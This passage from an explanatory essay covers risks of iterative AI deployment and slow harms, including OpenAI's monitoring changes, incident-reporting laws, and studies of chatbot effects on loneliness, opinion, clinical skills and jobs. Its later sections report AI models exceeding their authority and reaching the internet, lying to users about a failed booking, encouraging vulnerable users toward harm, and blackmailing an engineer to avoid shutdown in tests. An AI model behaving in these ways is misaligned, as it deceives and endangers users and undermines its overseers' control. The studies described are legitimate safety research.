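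OpenAI also changed its internal testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

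A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting changes. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

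Those 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In the later failure that Robinson criticised, the alarm went off two and a half hours before anyone stopped the run, so nearly all the delay came from deciding whether to stop it. The automatic stop should remove that delay for the one event it covers. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the servers were working normally and the decision to withdraw the model depended on judging its tone.

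The November arrangements also include safety cases, in which a developer must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to continue. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Brundage had complained about where OpenAI's earlier approach placed it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also thinks progress has outpaced the methods for managing risk, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute offers to help write standards but does not propose to impose them.

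### Laws on reporting incidents

Governments have begun to require some of the reports that companies used to publish by choice. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

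The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Claude's faults would qualify. The tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes caused by rofecoxib would not have counted as a catastrophe, because they did not come from a single incident.

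The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Since 2 August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. An incident is serious if the model directly or indirectly caused a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

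The Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and some medical devices. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The word "indirectly" could include slow or diffuse harm, but, as with drug reactions, someone has to suspect the connection before they can report it. The laws are still better than leaving each company to choose what to publish, and they give officials a chance to notice that two developers have had the same problem.

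*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early risks bad rules and waiting risks serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence needed for later rules, and it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But Ziosi thinks California needs to do more to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

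### What OpenAI and its critics conclude

OpenAI thinks these events support iterative deployment. It wrote that the long-running model "reinforced the value" of the practice, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It similarly concluded from GPT-4o that real use helps reveal subtle problems its tests miss. It called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and changed its procedures within weeks.

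Critics think the same events show a company discovering dangers after it has created them. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may already have passed the level of risk at which it committed, in its Preparedness Framework, to "halt further development". That commitment was voluntary, so OpenAI was largely judging its own compliance. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that a temporary pause by one company was not enough and that governments should stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. Barez welcomed the cancelled launch but did not want such decisions to depend on a company's voluntary process.

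OpenAI is right that use revealed failures its tests had missed. But the agents were used inside the company, so these cases are better evidence for observing models closely under realistic conditions than for releasing them to the public. The break-in also harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

It is less clear whether each round made the next system safer. The long-running model exceeded its authority in the first half of 2026, other agents did so in July, a research model reached the internet in September, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of the same kind of behaviour that month. Meanwhile, OpenAI's response time fell from weeks in July to hours later in the year. The models were becoming more capable, so the same fault may have persisted because the corrections failed, or because each correction worked and the next model found new ways around it. To distinguish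 between these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish how often each successive model exceeds its authority per thousand sessions, on tasks of equal difficulty and with the same monitoring.

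## Studies of slow and diffuse effects of AI use

AI companies learned of most of the faults they have described because somebody noticed them. To find slow or diffuse harm, researchers have to follow people over time or compare people who use AI differently, and a few teams have begun to do this. Developers hold most of the data, so it matters who ran each study.

### Loneliness and attachment

Many people now talk to chatbots for company, which could relieve their loneliness or replace their friends. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The MIT Media Lab ran the trial with OpenAI, which employed four of the eleven authors. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one. They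 also randomised the topic, which could be personal, impersonal or the participant's choice.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. At the end, people who spoke to ChatGPT were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. But the researchers adjusted this comparison for time spent using ChatGPT, which participants chose after the random assignment, so it is less reliable than an ordinary randomised result.

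Participants who used ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on ChatGPT more. This is only a correlation. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for that.

The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening, or about effects that take longer than a month to appear. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered a breakdown, the risk could have been as high as 3 in 1,000.

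Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a larger trial in which no AI developer supplied the chatbot's data. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of an openly available model to produce five versions, ranging from one that acted cold and formal to one that acted very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

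In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A developer that compared the versions for a day would have seen only that users liked the warm ones.

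Kirk and colleagues also looked for damage to mental health and found little. The warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than a separate group who had used the AI only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

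An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be negligible for one person, but it could matter across a population. If emotional health follows a bell curve and 10 per cent of people are unwell enough to need help, a shift of that size for the worse raises the figure to about 10.9 per cent. Among 100 million users, that is 900,000 more people who need help. The trial had no randomised group without AI, so it could also have missed any harm that warm and cold AI do equally.

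Over the month, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency, but about a quarter would have shown it if everyone's scores had drifted at random. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern.

Both trials enrolled adults, but much of the concern is about teenagers. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI for companionship.

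A survey can measure such use but has trouble showing its effects. If 20 per cent of teenagers are lonely, a random sample of 10,000 could detect a difference of about two and a half percentage points between the 70 per cent who use AI companions and the rest. It could not show whether the companions made teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers sought out companions. Researchers would have to question the same people over several years, and even then something else in their lives might explain both the loneliness and the use of companions.

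### Political opinions

A chatbot could change the result of an election by influencing its users without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to produce this kind of harm. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another got an ordinary chatbot, and the third got an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

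The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

That gap helps to explain a puzzle about AI persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI beat championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds, and was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at that rate, about 8 points would be left after a month.

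Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of such persuasion outside experiments and found none. A plausible reason, offered by Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot, unlike an experimenter, cannot make users sit through an argument. Most people ask about recipes, homework or work, and leave if the answer turns into a long argument.

The covert trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make smaller shifts detectable, but the measured effect was less than a third of that size, so it may be hard to tell from zero. If the effect is real, it could involve many people, since a shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users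 is a million people. Polls could easily miss a shift that small, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The lack of evidence outside experiments is therefore only limited reassurance.

The trial covered one policy for two months. A slant in every political answer over several years might have a larger effect, or users might recognise the slant and stop paying attention.

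### Doctors' skills

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If doctors come to rely on it, they may get worse at finding adenomas without it.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The data were compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

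Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the fall. Each did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, so each would have found adenomas in about two fewer patients than at the earlier rate. A missed adenoma may take ten years to become cancer. Monitoring the software would not have revealed the problem either, since the fall was in the doctors' performance without it.

But Budzyń and colleagues had no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or that detection may have changed with the season or already been falling. The review found no other study with direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills.

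A later Norwegian trial did not find the same harm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 hospital and clinic doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than a confirmed adenoma. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but this was about the same as at the start after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

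Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that stops using the software, but few hospitals intend to stop.

The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss like the one in Poland. Among the experienced doctors, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about five and a half percentage points, and its result is compatible with a true fall to roughly 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. A study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline over three years but had the same problem. To separate the effect of AI use from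 that of practice, hospitals could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI and regularly test both groups without it.

### Signs of harm in conversations

AI companies can also search their own records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

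These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any population are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI gives no background rate for similar people who do not use the product. OpenAI also acknowledges that the signs are so rare that small errors in detection make a big difference. If 0.05 per cent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system caught four-fifths of them but wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 other users, it would report 0.07 per cent, and three in seven of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

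OpenAI warns that it may change its definitions and methods, so its figures may not be comparable from one year to the next. Randomly assigning users to different versions would avoid this problem, because OpenAI could use the same method to count cases in both groups. It would need about 2.4 million users on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase in signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has enough users to do this, but its October figures include no such comparison.

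OpenAI used what it had learned to change the model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. Both figures measure what the model wrote, not whether fewer users became ill or hurt themselves. Similarly, the hospital trials changed what staff did more often than they improved patients' health.

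*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study with co-authors from the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. The study calls this "disempowerment potential".

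The most common severe form was distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief that the government was stalking them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. Counting moderate cases as well as severe ones, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

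In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief and acted on it. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed they were right. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

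Privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether the same person kept returning. They think the harm compounds, which means a hundred conversations that each encourage a user slightly could do more damage than one severe case. With this method, they would rate each of the hundred as mild. OpenAI calls recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

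Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have caused the rise, but different users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes.

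Both companies' analyses required access to the conversations, so outsiders cannot easily check the results or repeat the analyses with another definition.

### Jobs for young people

AI may harm some people who never use it. If a firm gives AI the work it used to give trainees, the developer's records will not show the people the firm did not hire. Labour statistics might reveal this harm, but careful researchers have so far reached different conclusions.

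In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Earlier that year Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent.

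These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish figures on pay and hours describe people who have jobs, while the American figure also reflects people whom firms never hired. If a fifth of young workers are in highly exposed jobs, a 13 per cent shortfall in those jobs amounts to about 2.6 per cent of youth employment, and less if some of the people not hired find other work. Hiring can also fall well before headcount does. A firm with 1,000 staff that takes on 40 young people in a year instead of 50 has cut youth hiring by a fifth, but its workforce is only 1 per cent smaller than it would have been.

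It is harder to establish whether AI caused the changes in employment, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and technology firms were ending a hiring boom that had begun in the pandemic. Software jobs are highly exposed to AI, and they also depended on that boom. Researchers can compare exposed occupations with others, but the two groups might have diverged even without AI.

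More years of data will help show whether the gap outlasts the slump, though they will not rule out every other explanation. AI companies could help by giving researchers secure access to records of which firms use their systems, for which tasks and since when. Researchers could then compare each firm's hiring before and after it adopted AI with hiring at similar firms that adopted it later. Early adopters may still differ from the other firms, and a firm that grows because of AI may take work from one that doesn't use it.

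### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that harms of this kind could add up to an existential catastrophe without any sudden advance in AI or any system that turns against people. Two of Kulveit's coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on Anthropic's study.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need an audience. This dependence gives people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, institutions will need people less, and those that keep people in charge for its own sake will lose out to competitors. Each institution can have a good reason for each step it takes toward replacing people. As people lose economic influence, they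 also find it harder to win laws that might protect them, so losses in one area make losses in another more likely.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might begin when people compete with teams of people and AI, before they compete with independent AI. If these teams do more work but their output reflects their members' values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

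This is the extreme case of a slow and diffuse harm for iterative deployment. Every release could pass its tests and please its users. There would be no incident to investigate and no society without AI for comparison. By the time the loss was clear, the people who wanted to reverse it might no longer have the power to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts assume AI advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because people losing their jobs and influence can strike, vote for restrictions or stop buying AI products, and any of these could slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Whether that pressure would be stronger than the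 resistance is a political question that researchers cannot settle by testing AI models.

People might also keep control through AI systems that loyally represent them, much as shareholders own companies they could not run. This depends on alignment working and on people owning or controlling enough of those systems to matter. People with no savings, job or effective vote would gain little from a loyal assistant.

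No existing study comes close to testing the whole argument, but researchers could check some of its predictions in the meantime. If the argument is right, wages should make up a shrinking share of national income, governments should rely less on taxing them, and officials should overrule AI recommendations less often. Each of these changes could have other causes, so none would prove the argument. But if AI took over much more of the world's work and all three measures stayed roughly where they are, the argument would be considerably weaker.

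## When correcting what is measured hides what is not

A slow or diffuse harm can go unnoticed because nobody measures it. Iterative deployment can also make such a harm worse. Each time developers change a model to improve some measure, they favour versions that score well on it, whether or not those versions are better in other ways. Wentworth's software executive saw fewer errors on the dashboard, although there were no fewer errors in reality, and users gave OpenAI's update to GPT-4o good ratings when it flattered them.

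A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose users' ratings depend equally on how good a model's advice is and how much it flatters them, and the two vary independently from version to version. A developer makes ten candidates and releases the one with the best ratings. On average, the winner's advice will be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical candidate's, and it will be more flattering by the same amount. After five such rounds, each starting from the last winner and with as much variation as the first, both will have risen by more than five standard deviations. Ratings would rise steadily and the advice really would be better, so the developer would have little reason to check for flattery.

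### Approval as a reward

A developer can create this pressure without choosing a measure at all. People tend to publish the chatbot answers that worked and discard the rest, and developers collect text from the web to train later models. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved that this process amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down. They use "iterative deployment" in a narrower sense than OpenAI does, for a cycle in which each model learns from the approved outputs of earlier ones:

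1. The current model attempts a set of tasks.
2. A user or a program accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The accepted answers join those from earlier models. If a task has several, only the best one stays.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on this collection, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to give such answers. The result is the next model.

The proof compares this with REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, each answer earns a reward R, and training makes the answer more likely in proportion to R. For N answers, the change to the model is:

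change = (1/N) × sum of [Rᵢ × the adjustment that makes answer i more likely]

If R is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the rejected answers drop out of the sum. The accepted answers give the same adjustment as fine-tuning on them would, multiplied by the share of answers that users accepted. So both methods push the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. If users accept 52 answers in 1,000, the REINFORCE step is 5.2 per cent as large as the fine-tuning step, which a developer could offset by changing one setting. Answers from earlier models complicate the proof, because the current model might never have produced them. In the equivalent reinforcement learning, each old answer has a weight that depends on how likely the older model was to give it compared with the current model.

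Corrêa and colleagues tried the cycle on Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They gave it 1,000 tasks in each of three planning puzzles: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing robots on Mars, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a maze. A program checked every plan, and if several plans solved the same task, the researchers kept the shortest. After five generations, the model solved almost three times as many block and Sokoban tasks as at the start, and five times as many Mars tasks.

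Most of the improvement on the block puzzle came from selecting only correct answers for training. With selection, the number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 154. When the researchers fine-tuned on all the answers, right and wrong, it rose only to 79, although the last model in that series had trained on 4,017 answers instead of 356. The researchers tested each model on the same tasks that supplied its training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would solve new puzzles. But the fifth generation had trained on solutions to 356 block tasks and solved fewer than half that number, so it was not just repeating them.

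The experiment did not test safety. A program checked exactly whether each plan worked, and no users took part. Corrêa and colleagues infer the danger from the proof that users' approval works as a reward. That reward, they argue, may pull against the developer's safety training, and any bias in what people approve of may build up over generations. The proof does not establish what users' approval would favour, which depends on the users.

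### Ratings from a vulnerable few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what happens when some people approve of harmful answers. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. In one setting, the model's travel-booking tool returned an error that users could not see and disliked hearing about, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Both habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already been through safety training.

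Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users from background information about each user. It encouraged them to do harmful things and behaved properly with everyone else.

An average over all users would barely show this. If the model gave bad advice to every vulnerable user and to nobody else, 98 per cent of conversations would be fine, and someone who read 100 at random would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as before training, probably because the questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. If so, asking more of the same questions would not have helped. A developer would have to test the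 model on vulnerable users separately, just as the vaccine monitors had to look at young people separately to find myocarditis.

The obvious corrections did not work well. Mixing standard safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Several research teams have found that penalising visible misconduct can make it less visible. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that another AI model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips.

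Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people give them. Some evidently do, since Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found that users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or values.

### Training on the test

Developers can also select for good results on their own tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of such tests.

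They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptation. That reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training on cases like the test improved the model's score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

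Another set of examples generalised much better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself is not tempted to misbehave. The set was only about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like cases, but the model trained on it did as well on the blackmail tests and best in the separate audits. The reasoning in the replies seems to have mattered most. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 per cent when Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and 19 per cent when the researchers left that step out.

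Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly cite this study, because Anthropic found a fault in one generation of models, worked out what their training lacked, and used that to improve later ones. But a model trained on either correction could score almost perfectly on the blackmail test, so the researchers needed audits that did not resemble the training to show which correction was better. Kutasov and colleagues add that even those audits cannot rule out a situation in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

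### Antibiotics within four hours

Hospitals have much longer experience of what happens when a measure becomes a target. One American target, which had some evidence behind it, required staff to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a study of nearly 14,000 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Among those who had not taken antibiotics before arriving, 6.8 per cent of those treated within four hours died in hospital, compared with 7.4 per cent of those treated later.

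In 2004 hospitals began publishing how often they met the target. The score covered only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. It left out anyone who received antibiotics but turned out to have heart failure instead, so a hospital could give many people unnecessary antibiotics without lowering its score.

Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, examined 518 patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 per cent. But doctors also misdiagnosed more patients, as the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 per cent. The death rate did not change significantly.

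Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, found a similar loss of accuracy when the limit dropped from eight hours to four. Patients in the later group had 39 per cent lower odds of meeting the standard criteria for pneumonia. Their average wait for antibiotics was 158 minutes, only slightly shorter than the 167 minutes before the change. American Medical News cites a study that linked overuse of antibiotics under the target to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile* at a small rural hospital.

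These studies had no control groups and covered few hospitals. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a national survey of emergency departments and did not find the same problem. Among 13,042 visits by adults with respiratory symptoms, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 per cent before hospitals began publishing their scores and 11 per cent afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34 per cent before and 35 per cent afterwards. Chance could easily explain both differences.

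The national result makes a large increase in unnecessary treatment unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. American emergency departments had about 8 million such visits a year, so one extra diagnosis per 100 visits would mean 80,000 extra diagnoses annually. The survey also counted diagnoses without checking whether they were right. The studies that found harm may have come from a minority of hospitals that reacted badly to the target.

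### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the English health service set strict targets for waiting times, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. At Bristol Eye Hospital, the target covered new patients but not follow-up appointments, where doctors catch slow diseases such as glaucoma. Patients often do not notice these diseases until the damage is permanent. The hospital's waiting-time figures improved, but its clinical director, Richard Harrad, told a parliamentary committee that the hospital was meeting the target by cancelling more than 1,000 follow-ups a month, and that 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

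A target requiring emergency department staff to discharge, admit or transfer nearly all patients within four hours appears to have done more good than harm, even though staff distorted their decisions to meet it. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that an unusual number of patients left just before the limit, and that doctors admitted more people to hospital in order to meet it. But they estimated that the target shortened waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced deaths among them by 14 per cent. The estimate depends on a model of how long those patients would otherwise have waited. No one could have distinguished this case from the one in Bristol from waiting times alone.

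### Penalties for readmission

In 2010 the United States announced that Medicare would pay less to hospitals whose patients came back too often within 30 days of leaving. The penalties began in October 2012 and are now capped at 3 per cent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. Readmissions fell. Hospitals could reduce them through better care, but *Association of Insurance Type With Inpatient Surgical 30-Day Readmissions* warns that they could also keep returning patients under observation or send them home from the emergency department, neither of which counts as a readmission. If some of those patients needed to be admitted, the policy may have caused deaths.

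Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays and found signs that the program had increased deaths. They divided ten years into four equal periods and compared the changes from one to the next. Deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising among heart failure patients, but they rose faster after the program was announced, and again after the penalties began. Compared with the earlier trend, the death rate in the last period was 0.25 percentage points higher for heart failure and 0.40 points higher for pneumonia. There was no such increase for heart attacks. If the policy caused the extra deaths, roughly 5,000 people died because of it in those two and a half years. Spread across some 3,000 hospitals, that is less than one death per hospital a year,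 too few for any hospital to have noticed.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, used much of the same Medicare data and reached the opposite conclusion. They plotted death rates by month and looked for a bend in the line when the government announced the policy or when the penalties began. The line for readmissions bent downwards after the announcement, but the line for deaths did not bend upwards at either date. Wadhera and colleagues' result could come from a trend that was already speeding up for other reasons, and Khera and colleagues' method might miss a harm that built up slowly.

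The result also depends on when the count begins. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge. If hospitals send dying patients home sooner, deaths after discharge rise and deaths in hospital fall, even if the total stays the same. The figures from Khera and colleagues allow a rough check. The last column combines the other two.

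| Condition | Died in hospital, 2006 → 2014 | Died within 30 days of discharge | Died in either period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 10.4% → 9.7% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 17.0% → 16.0% |
| Heart failure | 4.3% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 11.4% → 12.4% |
| Pneumonia | 5.3% → 4.0% | 7.6% → 8.6% | 12.5% → 12.3% |

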